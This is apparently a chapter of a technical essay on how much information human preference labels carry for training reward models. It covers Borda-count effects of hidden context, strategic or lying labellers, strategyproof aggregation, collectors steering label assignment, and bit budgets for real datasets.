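*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the labeller was or what criterion they used. It proves that when hidden context is present, standard Bradley–Terry fitting ranks outcomes by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an outcome beats a randomly drawn alternative. The result assumes unlimited labels and a model that can give each outcome any score.

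Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, small changes to an outcome's reward r(y) no longer improve the loss. This requires the model's average predicted win rate for y to equal the observed one:

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where E averages over the alternatives z. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so outcomes with higher win rates must have higher rewards. In the earlier example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 64% and C wins 26%, which is why the fit puts B first. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training leads to the Copeland rule instead, which counts how many pairwise majorities an outcome wins. That rule puts A first.

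The Borda count can differ from the ranking by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose the information costs 80% of users 1 point of reward and is worth 10 points to the other 20%. On average it is worth 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. No method can always recover the average from such comparisons, because they do not show how much each group gains or loses. The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every outcome. (The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences.)

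*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking options by win rate can favour mediocre outcomes. In its example, one user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Medium summaries still rank first because they win 50.3% of their comparisons against the other two.

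The ranking also depends on which alternatives are included. Shirali and colleagues estimated group rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and calculated the Borda count for different mixes of alternatives. Changing the mix could change the ranking in 20% of the questions and the top answer in 9%. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make this problem worse, because they generate many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as another alternative.

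### Restoring what pooling removed

A project can recover much of this by asking some people the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement by τ, the variance between people's average answers when A counts as 1 and B as −1. They prove that

τ/2 = (disagreement between different people) − (disagreement of people with themselves).

If different people disagree half the time but each person changes their answer only 10% of the time, τ is 0.8, close to the maximum of 1 that two firm camps would produce. τ would look too high if people remembered their first answer. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people stuck with only 73.9% of the answers they had first called "much better", so even strong preferences can change. Repeating questions does not reveal how many people have no preference, so the project also needs to let some labellers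 decline to choose. In simulations, only repeats combined with an option to decline reliably distinguished noise, opposed camps and forced choices.

Knowing who gave each label helps even if everyone has the same objective. Suppose half the labels come from someone with a flip rate of 5% and half from someone with a flip rate of 35%. A learner that knows which labels are whose gets up to 0.39 bits per label on average, compared with 0.28 if it can only assume the average flip rate of 20%. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) also lets the learner choose whom to ask. The less accurate person is sometimes the better choice, because mistakes can reveal the size of a preference.

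Another approach learns a distribution of scores for each outcome instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset where labellers judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When the model trained on the combined data, the responses themselves explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The low figure was a correct sign that the combined data left something out. The researchers then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises responses that score differently on the two criteria. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm, the best version of this method preferred the harmful response 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower.

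Such a model needs either extra assumptions or extra data. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can reliably recover the spread of people's rewards from anonymous labels alone, so the spread in that experiment partly reflects the assumed form of the distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several labels per comparison and keeps the share of votes for each side. Zhang and colleagues also trained on every individual label, and their distributional model was much better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. Recording the context can also help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format, and that recording the preference behind each pair helped prevent this.

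If the goal is the average reward and one person of each type labels every pair, there is an exact method that uses only the unanimous pairs. When the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all k of them pick A rather than all picking B are

exp(Δ₁ + … + Δₖ),

where Δᵢ is A's lead in reward for person i. The log odds among unanimous pairs are therefore k times the average lead. In an experiment with three simulated types of user, Shirali and colleagues found that this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

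The method wastes most of its data when people disagree strongly. If A leads by 3 for one person and trails by 3 for another, they give the same answer only 9% of the time, and the learner discards the other 91% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, no method that trains the language model directly on the labels can use the discarded pairs and still guarantee finding the best policy for the average reward. They suggest learning a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the labels but can require up to k times as many bits.

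## Allow for labellers and collectors who choose strategically

People who give or collect feedback often care about what the system learns from it. A labeller who wants the system to learn quickly can pick the most instructive pairs, and one who wants to sway the result can lie or exaggerate. A collector can choose which labellers judge which pairs. These choices can change how much information the labels carry, or whose preferences they reflect.

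### A helpful labeller who picks the pairs

If the labeller chooses the comparisons, the limit of n bits for n labels no longer holds, because the query terms in the chain rule, I(R; Qᵢ | Zᵢ₋₁), need not be zero.

In the eight-outcome example, a learner that chooses its own comparisons needs at least 16 error-free labels. A customer who knows the whole ranking can convey it with seven, by comparing the best draft with the second, the second with the third, and so on. *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders* (Goldman, Rivest and Schapire, 1993) shows that the n − 1 neighbouring pairs are the fewest that fix a ranking of n items.

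Seven labels can carry at most 7 bits, but specifying the ranking takes 15.3. Most of that information comes from the choice of pairs. Someone who knew that the customer always compares neighbours in the ranking could link the seven pairs into a chain without seeing any answers, and would lack only its direction. The pairs therefore supply 14.3 bits, and the answers supply the remaining bit.

A learner that doesn't know how the customer chose the pairs can still deduce the ranking, because it considered most of the answers unlikely. If the customer starts from the top, the learner gives "A over B" a probability of ½, then "B over C" ⅓, then "C over D" ¼, and so on, down to ⅛ for the seventh answer. These probabilities multiply to 1 in 40,320. The answers can exceed the 1-bit limit because it holds only on average, and this customer keeps choosing pairs whose answers the learner considers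 unlikely.

We can restore a limit by counting the pair as part of the message. With eight outcomes there are 28 pairs and two answers to each, so a submission has 56 possible values and

I(R;Zₙ) ≤ n log₂ 56 ≈ 5.81 n.

For m outcomes, n submissions can convey at most n log₂[m(m − 1)] bits. With eight outcomes, two submissions allow only 3,136 different messages, fewer than the 40,320 possible strict rankings, so conveying the ranking takes at least three submissions.

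Three submissions are enough if the customer and the learner agree on a codebook beforehand, even if every label has to be true. Each ranking is compatible with 28³ = 21,952 series of three submissions, and each series is compatible with at most 20,160 rankings. Hall's theorem on matchings then guarantees that each ranking can be assigned its own compatible series. But a customer who can use a codebook with 40,320 entries could just as well write down the ranking.

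### Teaching dimension

Research on machine teaching measures what a helpful teacher can achieve without a codebook. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that keeps every candidate consistent with the examples it has seen. They define the *teaching dimension* of a target as the smallest number of examples that rules out every other candidate. The teaching dimension of any ranking of eight outcomes is 7.

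The teaching dimension can be far smaller than the entropy. The earlier listener with 1,000 possible ranges might have to answer 500 questions, but can reveal the right range with a single example of a setting they like. That example carries about 10 bits, nearly all of them in the choice of setting. Features can help a teacher too. *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020) treats each possible ranking as a region of space bounded by comparisons, so the teacher only has to give the comparisons that bound the right region. If 100 songs differ only in tempo and a listener prefers those closest to some ideal tempo, two comparisons are enough to determine the whole ranking.

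The definition has to exclude codebooks, or the numbers would mean little. Goldman and colleagues exclude them by requiring the teacher's examples to work for every learner that stays consistent with those examples. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a weaker condition, which lets the learner favour some candidates over others. Once the learner has settled on a candidate, further examples that fit that candidate must not make it switch to another.

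Even this weaker condition rules out the three-submission code. If two rankings differ only by a swap of adjacent items, they disagree about one pair, so at least one of their two messages must include that pair. Otherwise both messages would be true of both rankings, and a learner that received them together would have to infer both rankings. Each ranking differs from seven others by such a swap, so the messages must contain at least 3.5 pairs on average.

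The saving also depends on the labeller wanting to help. In *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026), the learner proposes a complete ranking and the labeller points out a pair in the wrong order. Each correction names one of 28 pairs, so it can carry up to 4.8 bits, but a labeller who always picks the least instructive mistake conveys much less. The number of rounds needed to rank n items then grows like n log n, as in ordinary sorting.

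Their method represents each ranking of n outcomes by a region of an n-dimensional cube, with all regions equal in volume. The learner proposes the ranking at the centre of gravity of the remaining regions. Each true correction makes a flat cut through the remaining volume and eliminates the side containing the centre. By Grünbaum's theorem, that side holds at least 1/e of the volume, so the correction eliminates at least 37% of the remaining rankings. With eight outcomes this minimum is 39%, and the learner finds the ranking after at most 21 corrections.

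### Lies

If the learner knows that a labeller always lies, it can reverse the labels and lose no information. Otherwise it cannot tell a ranking from its reverse, as described earlier. If the two are equally likely, one bit of uncertainty remains however many ordinary comparisons the labeller answers. Without that bit, the company cannot tell whether it is sending the customer's favourite draft or the one they like least. A single comparison with a known answer, such as a draft against the same draft with half its words missing, would resolve the uncertainty unless the liar recognises the test and answers truthfully.

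A labeller who lies only now and then is harder to deal with. The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam each proposed a game in which one player thinks of a number and the other has to find it with yes-or-no questions, although some answers may be lies. Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one lie is allowed. The answer is 25, compared with 20 without lies, and Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a short proof. For any even number N of candidates, the minimum is the smallest q for which

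N(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

The q + 1 is the number of different series of answers each candidate can lead to, one without a lie and q with a lie in one position. No two candidates may share a series.

For the 40,320 rankings, 19 questions are too few, because 40,320 × 20 = 806,400 is more than 2¹⁹ = 524,288. With 20 questions, 40,320 × 21 = 846,720 is below 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Allowing one lie raises the minimum from 16 to 20. The same counting gives at least 24 questions for two lies and 27 for three.

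*The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) explains the extra questions in terms of information. By the end of the game, the learner knows both the ranking and where the lie was, if there was one. With 20 questions there are 21 possibilities for the lie, including none, and identifying the right one can take up to 4.4 bits. Adding the 15.3 bits for the ranking gives 19.7 bits.

The figure of 20 assumes that any yes-or-no question can be asked, so it is only a lower bound for comparisons. Each pair of neighbours in the ranking needs its own direct comparison, and a single answer might be the lie, so each pair needs at least two. A learner could sort the drafts with at most 16 comparisons and then ask about the seven neighbouring pairs again. If all seven answers match the first ones, the ranking is certain, but the checks bring the total to as many as 23 comparisons even though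 nobody lied. Dagan and colleagues report that, in general, allowing k lies when sorting n items adds a number of comparisons proportional to nk.

Lies slow learning just as much when the labeller corrects complete rankings. Alon and colleagues prove that each false correction can add on the order of n rounds, because the learner must always propose a proper ranking. If it could propose preferences that form a cycle, each lie would add only a constant number of rounds.

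A learner can often detect a lie from the answers that follow it, such as the commuter's run of refusals after one wrong answer. In Dagan and colleagues' method, the learner watches roughly the next log₂ d answers after the d-th question. If they nearly all point the same way, it asks the d-th question again 2k + 1 times, takes the majority answer, and restarts from there. Finding one of N equally likely numbers this way takes only about log₂ N + k log₂ log₂ N questions.

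Lies that someone places deliberately are much worse than random errors at the same rate. With independent random errors, enough labels will produce the right answer almost every time, even at a flip rate of 40%. Against a labeller who may lie in any fraction p of the answers, the results that Dagan and colleagues collect are stricter:

| When the limit on lies applies | Largest fraction the learner can overcome |
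|---|---|
| Over the whole list, with questions fixed in advance | one quarter |
| Over the whole series, with adaptive questions | anything below one third |
| At every point in an adaptive series | anything below one half |

Above these limits, no number of questions guarantees the right answer, because the labeller can hold back lies and use them on the few questions that matter most.

### Labellers who want to sway the result

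Labellers may gain from exaggerating their preferences. Suppose five people want an assistant's formality, on a scale from 0 to 10, to be 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the developer uses the average, which is 5. If the last person claims to want 10, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to what they really want. They would make the same claim if they wanted any level from 6 to 10. If the learner initially considers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 equally likely, it needs 2.3 bits to tell them apart, and the claim provides none of them.

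People can exaggerate a preference in comparisons by answering more consistently than the preference warrants. If someone's reward for A is 0.5 higher than for B, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will pick A 62% of the time. Picking A every time makes the difference look far larger. The labels then seem unusually clean, but they no longer show the size of the preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) connects the problem to the Borda count, which standard training implicitly uses and which people can manipulate by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

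A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. One maximises a cautious estimate of the average reward, and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off person. For the first, they construct a case in which one dishonest labeller makes the result almost as bad as possible, however many others are honest.

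They also prove that if a learning method of this kind is strategyproof, the average reward with k labellers can be as low as 1/k of the best achievable. Any such method can serve as a voting rule, with the system's possible behaviours as the candidates and the labellers as the voters. If the learning method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the rule either always picks the favourite of one fixed voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options. The first kind of rule can go against everyone else's wishes, and the second does badly when both options are nearly worthless.

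Suppose ten people each have a favourite option that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and there is a compromise worth 0.99 to everybody. Letting one person decide is strategyproof, but that person picks their own favourite, so the average reward is 0.1. Choosing that person at random is also strategyproof and gives the same average. More labels cannot reduce this loss, because even a learner that had all ten exact reward functions could not act on them without giving people a reason to lie.

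### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions. In the formality example, the median is 5, and the person who wants 8 cannot raise it. Claiming 10 leaves it at 5, and claiming less than 5 lowers it. Their method applies the same idea to reward functions that are weighted sums of known features:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeller's answers.
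2. Put a margin of error around each set.
3. Take the median of each weight across labellers, for every combination of values within those margins.
4. Choose the behaviour whose worst expected reward under these medians is highest.

The method works only if the system can adjust each feature independently. If a detailed answer has to be long, a labeller might get more detail by misreporting their view of length. When the features are independent, the best behaviour is to push each one as far as possible in the direction its median weight favours. With exactly known weights and an odd number of labellers, this is the same as a majority vote on each feature's direction, so the rule uses one bit per feature from each person. In the earlier example, the ten weights took 66 bits to specify, but the rule would use only 10.

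Because the weights are estimates, people can still gain a little by lying. The gain is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels from each person. Halving this limit takes four times as many labels. κ measures how well a person's comparisons cover everything the system might do. Ordinary guarantees only need good coverage of the best behaviour, but this one needs broader coverage because a lie could lead the system to any behaviour.

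If everyone reports truthfully, the shortfall in average reward is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

with the second term also multiplied by a coverage factor. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. When the number of labellers doubles, each one has to give four times as many labels to keep the second term the same, so the total rises eightfold.

The first term relies on the median weight settling near the average as more people take part, which doesn't happen in a lopsided population. In the earlier example of the college-advice chatbot, users gain on average from the Pell Grant information but the median user loses, so a median rule would leave the information out no matter how many people took part.

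### Votes, lotteries and payments

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, do not assume that features are independent. They set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules for combining them are strategyproof. They show that such a rule must offer each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports, and then give the person their favourite item from it. The median is such a rule. If the other four people report 2, 4, 5 and 6, the fifth can move the median anywhere from 4 to 5, and someone who prefers 8 gets 5, the closest available value, by reporting honestly.

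One family of strategyproof rules takes a separate vote on each choice the system will face, and counts only which option each person prefers. Another picks a dictator at random, and a single model can reproduce the expected result of that lottery. People gain nothing by exaggerating under either kind of rule, because both ignore how strongly people feel. As a result, both can miss a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their favourite. Nobody has explicitly described all the strategyproof rules, even for simple lotteries over a few options.

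Developers could also pay people for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several schemes that work without a known right answer. The simplest, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match. This encourages care, but someone with unusual tastes earns more by guessing the popular answer, so the labels lose information about minority preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts each worker's weight over time to give honest workers more influence or pay. But Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real projects.

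### Collectors who decide who judges what

Honest labels can also mislead if someone chooses who labels what to suit a purpose. Suppose half of a community considers an assistant's health answers unsafe and its politics answers safe, and the other half thinks the reverse. One hundred people judge one answer each, 50 on each topic. If the organiser assigns them at random, about half the labels on each topic will be "unsafe". An organiser who knows their views can give the health answers to the first group and the politics answers to the second, and then every label will be "unsafe", with the same number of honest labels.

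A learner that assumes random assignment will conclude that the whole community finds all the answers unsafe. Someone who knew the organiser's method could have predicted every label, so the labels would have given them no information about the community.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested how far a collector with less complete knowledge could steer the result. They took existing datasets in which many people had judged many items, and simulated a project that could collect only a few judgements from each person. The collector knew people's past judgements and the content of the new items, but not the new judgements. It predicted how each person would judge each item, then chose the assignment of people to items with the highest or lowest total prediction. Each person's workload and the number of people per item stayed fixed, as did the demographic mix where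 the design specified one. The researchers then trained a model on the selected people's real judgements, without information about who had given them.

The first tests used DICES, a dataset of safety judgements on chatbot conversations. The table shows how much the steered assignment raised the share of new items that a small language model flagged as unsafe, compared with the average of six assignments that ignored past judgements.

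| Design | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 104 people, first split of the items | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 104 people, second split | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| 144 people, 3 judgements each | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 144 people, 9 judgements each | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first two rows come from the same people and the same conversations, divided differently, so the size of the effect is very hard to predict. The last row is weak evidence. Compared with the two neutral assignments Liu and colleagues used at first, the change was −5.5 points, with an interval from −17.0 to 3.6. Neutral assignments in that design also led to models that disagreed with one another on 13% of decisions, so chance matters a good deal when only three people judge each item.

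The results were steadier when 48 people rated hazards in road videos. Steering upwards raised the model's average rating by 3.6 points out of 100 (95% interval 2.4 to 4.9), and steering downwards lowered it by 3.5 (2.6 to 4.4). The share of videos flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward steering.

The collector's influence came from knowing what each person thought of particular kinds of content. Knowing that someone gives high ratings in general doesn't help, because that person makes the same number of judgements wherever the collector assigns them. When Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's unusual ratings among the past videos that person had rated, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to about zero. With only 16 past ratings linked to each person, instead of 288, the gap was 2.3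 points.

They also tested a remedy: a rule that ignores judgements makes half of the assignments, and the collector makes the rest. On the road videos, this reduced the gap from 7.0 points to 2.8, a fall of 4.3 (95% interval 3.5 to 5.1), without reducing the number of judgements. With a second type of image model, the gap fell from 9.0 to 3.5, although that model predicted ratings less accurately than a constant guess. Quotas for how many items of each kind a person judges were less reliable. They reduced the gap on the road videos but showed no clear benefit on the chatbot conversations.

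### How far assignment alone can go

Liu and colleagues prove that a collector who knows everyone's full rankings can sometimes produce any result. For eight outcomes, their construction uses 1,596 people. If everyone answered every question, each of the 28 pairs would split 812 to 784, and the majorities would all agree with one ranking. But if each person answers only some of the pairs, the collector can choose who answers what to obtain any of the 2²⁸ possible patterns of majorities, including the reverse ranking or a cycle, so all 28 bits in the pattern reflect the collector's choice. This works even when everyone answers the same number of pairs, every pair gets the same number of answers, and each person answers 27 of the 28 pairs.

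The construction depends on very close votes. If the full population's winning margin on a pair is larger than the number of people not asked about it, no assignment of labellers to pairs can reverse the result. Large margins and wide coverage therefore protect a project, but few projects ask most of their labellers about the same pair.

Deliberately flipping labels after collection can also steer a model, but asking people to confirm their recorded answers would expose it. That check would not expose a steered assignment, because the labels are honest. A project should therefore record how it assigned the work, what the organisers knew about the labellers, and how many judgements each person gave. Random assignment is the simplest safeguard, because the choice of labeller then cannot depend on their likely answers.

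## Work out the budget for a language-model reward model

In the example of the customer with eight drafts, there was one ranking to find. A reward model for a language model has to score any answer to any prompt, so we can't list and count its candidate objectives. We can still count the labels, and their number limits how many bits they can hold.

### An audit of three datasets

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses labels from three experts on each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Those 16,953 two-way labels can carry at most 16,953 bits. But there is at most 1 bit to learn about which report in a pair is better, however many experts answer, so the ceiling is 5,651 bits.

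Labelling errors reduce the information further. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 17% if all pairs are equally hard. Three such labels then give at most 0.67 bits about the right answer for each pair, or 3,800 bits for the whole dataset. If the disagreement comes entirely from pairs on which everyone guesses, only 42.8% of the pairs provide any information, and the total is 2,400 bits. Either way, almost 17,000 expert judgements provide fewer than 4,000 bits about which reports are better. Labels have not become clearly less noisy since 2022, when InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time.

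Larger datasets can supply more bits. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of answers, each with three retained ratings on a six-step scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people from five countries made 233,319 choices, each among four answers.

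| Dataset | Judgements | Possible answers | Most bits from each | Most bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 16,953 | 2 | 1 | 16,953 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 121,428 | 6 | 2.58 | 314,000 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 4 | 2 | 467,000 |

HelpSteer3-Preference reports high agreement, with a weighted κ of 0.890, but we cannot use it to discount the ceiling because the researchers filtered out disagreement before calculating it. Three to five people rated each pair. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the best three would show perfect agreement from random choices. A team that wants to count bits needs the agreement rate from before filtering.

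Some of the 2.58 bits also carry information about the raters. Two companies supplied annotators, and one company's ratings cluster around "better" while the other's cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer ratings, though the prompts also differed between the companies.

Splitting a choice into pairs adds rows but no information, as with the graded mathematics solutions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyzed part of the Community Alignment dataset and split 3,144 four-way choices into 9,432 pairs. Splitting the whole dataset this way would produce about 700,000 rows, but it would still hold at most 467,000 bits.

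A choice among four answers also reveals nothing about a value that none of them expresses. When Zhang, Milli and their colleagues sampled four answers independently from each of several language models, an average of only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Community Alignment used that method for three of the four answers in each conversation's first turn.

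### Eight billion weights

A language model with eight billion weights stores 128 billion bits in them, at 16 bits each. Community Alignment supplies at most one bit for every 274,000 of those. To supply the rest, everyone on Earth would have to answer about 16 two-way questions without a mistake.

If the starting weights, the software and its random numbers are fixed, training on the choices in Community Alignment can produce at most about 2^467,000 of the 2^128,000,000,000 possible weight settings.

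The labels don't have to determine every weight, because many settings of the weights give every answer practically the same score and so count as one objective. Pretraining also rules out most objectives before any labels are collected. If it leaves a million equally plausible ones, 20 bits are enough to identify one of them, whether the model has eight thousand weights or eight billion.

### Pretraining as a prior

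In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe a simple reward model as a logistic regression on features that the pretrained model has already computed. LLaMA 7B has about 7 billion weights but supplies only 4,096 features, so the labels have to determine 4,096 regression weights. That takes 13,600 bits at a tolerance of one part in ten and 27,200 at one part in a hundred. The research-report labels supply far fewer bits than either figure, while HelpSteer3-Preference could supply enough for either. These requirements are probably too high, since they treat every value of every regression weight as equally likely, when many features may hardly matter. They are also a rough guide, because developers usually adjust the rest of the network too.

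Experiments on other tasks suggest that a pretrained model may need little new information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could achieve up to half of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, and their positions add no information because the researchers picked them at random. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can bring out much of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability. Both papers concern abilities, however, and a model that can recognise a considerate answer may still need many labels to learn how much people value consideration over accuracy.

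*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how a label about one answer can improve a model's reward estimates for others. It treats possible answers as points in a network. Each comparison links two answers, and pretraining adds links between answers whose rewards tend to rise and fall together across the reward models that fine-tuning could produce. The model estimates how much better one answer is than another by combining evidence along the paths between them, and each link adds some variance. With enough links from pretraining, a few comparisons can connect a huge number of answers.

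The theory optimistically assumes that a trained reward model uses this evidence almost as well as possible. It still led to a practical proposal to generate answers as a tree, so that many share an opening and then diverge, and to compare those answers. On three language tasks, the resulting systems beat the baselines 65% of the time on average.

### Personal reward models from a few answers

The best evidence that a good prior reduces the number of labels comes from models of individual users. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each user's reward as

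r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The base functions φ are the same for everyone, and labels from many people determine them. A new user's labels only have to determine the J weights λ. On one dataset, gains were small beyond six base functions. With six weights, 15 labels can carry at most 2.5 bits for each, enough to place it in one of five or six intervals.

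Twenty-eight volunteers each saw 30 prompts, with two answers per prompt. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers did not know that the purpose of the questions had changed. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

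The base functions in that study came from users simulated by language models. Each simulated user had preferences on two of seven attributes, such as length, and each preference could go one of two opposite ways. That makes 84 kinds of user, so telling them apart takes only 6.4 bits. In tests on these users, with a language model as the judge, adapted answers won 77% of the time after five labels, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Ten labels can carry 6.4 bits, so we would expect the win rate to level off. Real people presumably differ in more ways.

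A few labels per person are enough only because other people's labels have already determined the base functions. The simulated dataset had 100 labels for each of its 84 users, or 8,400 in all. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a separate model for each user without shared functions, and each model needed about 25 times as much data from its user to do as well. By the chain rule, the total number of bits for a population is the number for the base functions, counted once, plus the number for each person's weights.

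*LoRe* (2025) divides the problem in the same way and fits only a few weights for each new user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) starts from an existing reward model and separates the preferences its users share from those on which they differ.

Some information about a person may not require labels. On three datasets in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a system given only a content profile of each user matched a strong method that used the user's labelled comparisons, though another method with labels did slightly better. The score measured overlap with a reference text, so the result is better evidence about imitating a user than about learning what the user wants.

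### The area above the plateau

The figures so far are only upper bounds on how much a reward model can learn from its labels. To estimate how much it actually learned, a team can have the model predict each label before training on that label and record the loss in bits.

An ideal learner has an expected total loss of H(L), compared with H(L|R) for someone who already knew the objective. The difference is I(R;L). On a graph of the learner's expected loss per label against the number of labels, I(R;L) is the area between the curve and the unavoidable loss from labellers' errors.

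Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a quantity that a team can compute from its training logs:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_final),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on label i before the model trains on it and L_final is the finished model's average loss on new labels.

Take an invented learning curve. The loss is 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels, when the model is guessing. After that, the loss on label i is

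0.8 + 0.2 × (i/100)^(−1/2),

up to 100,000 labels. The curve falls towards a plateau of 0.8. The first 100 labels contribute 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits of area, and the rest contribute about

0.2 × 100 × 2 × (√1,000 − 1) = 1,225 bits.

The total is about 1,245 bits, or 0.012 bits per label.

The area depends heavily on which loss is taken as the plateau. The EDL formula uses the final loss, which is still 0.806 after 100,000 labels, and gives only 612 bits. The larger figure uses the best loss the model could ever reach, which a team has to extrapolate. The area also depends on when training stops. With this curve, four times as many labels give about twice the area.

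Large models train in big batches and often make several passes over the data, so the loss on each label before the model trains on it may not be available. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) retrains the model at a few exponentially spaced dataset sizes and tests each version on the next block of data. For the invented curve, a team could retrain at 100, 200, 400 labels and so on up to 51,200. This would give about 1,520 bits for 102,400 labels, compared with a true area under the curve of 1,260 bits. The estimate is too high because each version stays fixed throughout its block, while the real curve keeps falling.

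Shuffling the labels is a useful check because it leaves nothing to learn, and Donoway and colleagues show that the expected EDL is then zero. They developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning and leave preference optimisation to later work. Fitting a reward model to labelled pairs is supervised learning, so the calculation applies to that stage but not to the reinforcement learning that follows.

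They also argue that one binary label can provide many bits about the rule behind the data. A lucky answer can, but a label provides at most 1 bit on average, and their formal result for EDL is consistent with this limit.

### When the area misleads

A learner that uses its labels badly lowers its loss slowly. If it eventually reaches the same plateau as a better learner, the area is too large, because the slow fall adds area without adding information about the objective. If it never reaches that plateau, the area above its own final loss may be too small. Comparisons between datasets should therefore use the same model and training method. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same area and describes it as a crude estimate rather than a rigorous one.

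Even for a perfect learner, the area includes bits about the labellers, such as a mistaken preference for long answers, and these cannot be distinguished from bits about the objective using the curve alone.

The plateau depends on the labeller model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two models' predictions of 1,812 human choices between pieces of behaviour. The first model assumed that people add up the rewards in each piece, and the second that they judge how far each piece falls short of the best possible behaviour. The losses were 0.62 and 0.57 nats, or 0.89 and 0.82 bits. A pure guess has a loss of 1 bit, so the same labels seem to contain 0.11 bits each under the first model and 0.18 under the second.

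The area also depends on the test set, and a single training run can produce a large area on one test and a negative area on another. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models on about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The loss fell steadily as the data grew on tests with deliberately misleading answers, but the loss of a model with 7 billion weights rose on some difficult coding and science questions.

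Rare cases barely affect the average loss. If a rule about drug doses matters in one pair out of a thousand and would reduce the loss by half a bit each time, learning it lowers the average by only 0.0005 bits, so a flat curve is no evidence that the model has learned it. The area also leaves out what the model knew from pretraining, so a small area may mean that the labels were poor or that the model had little left to learn.

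### More labels, noisier labels

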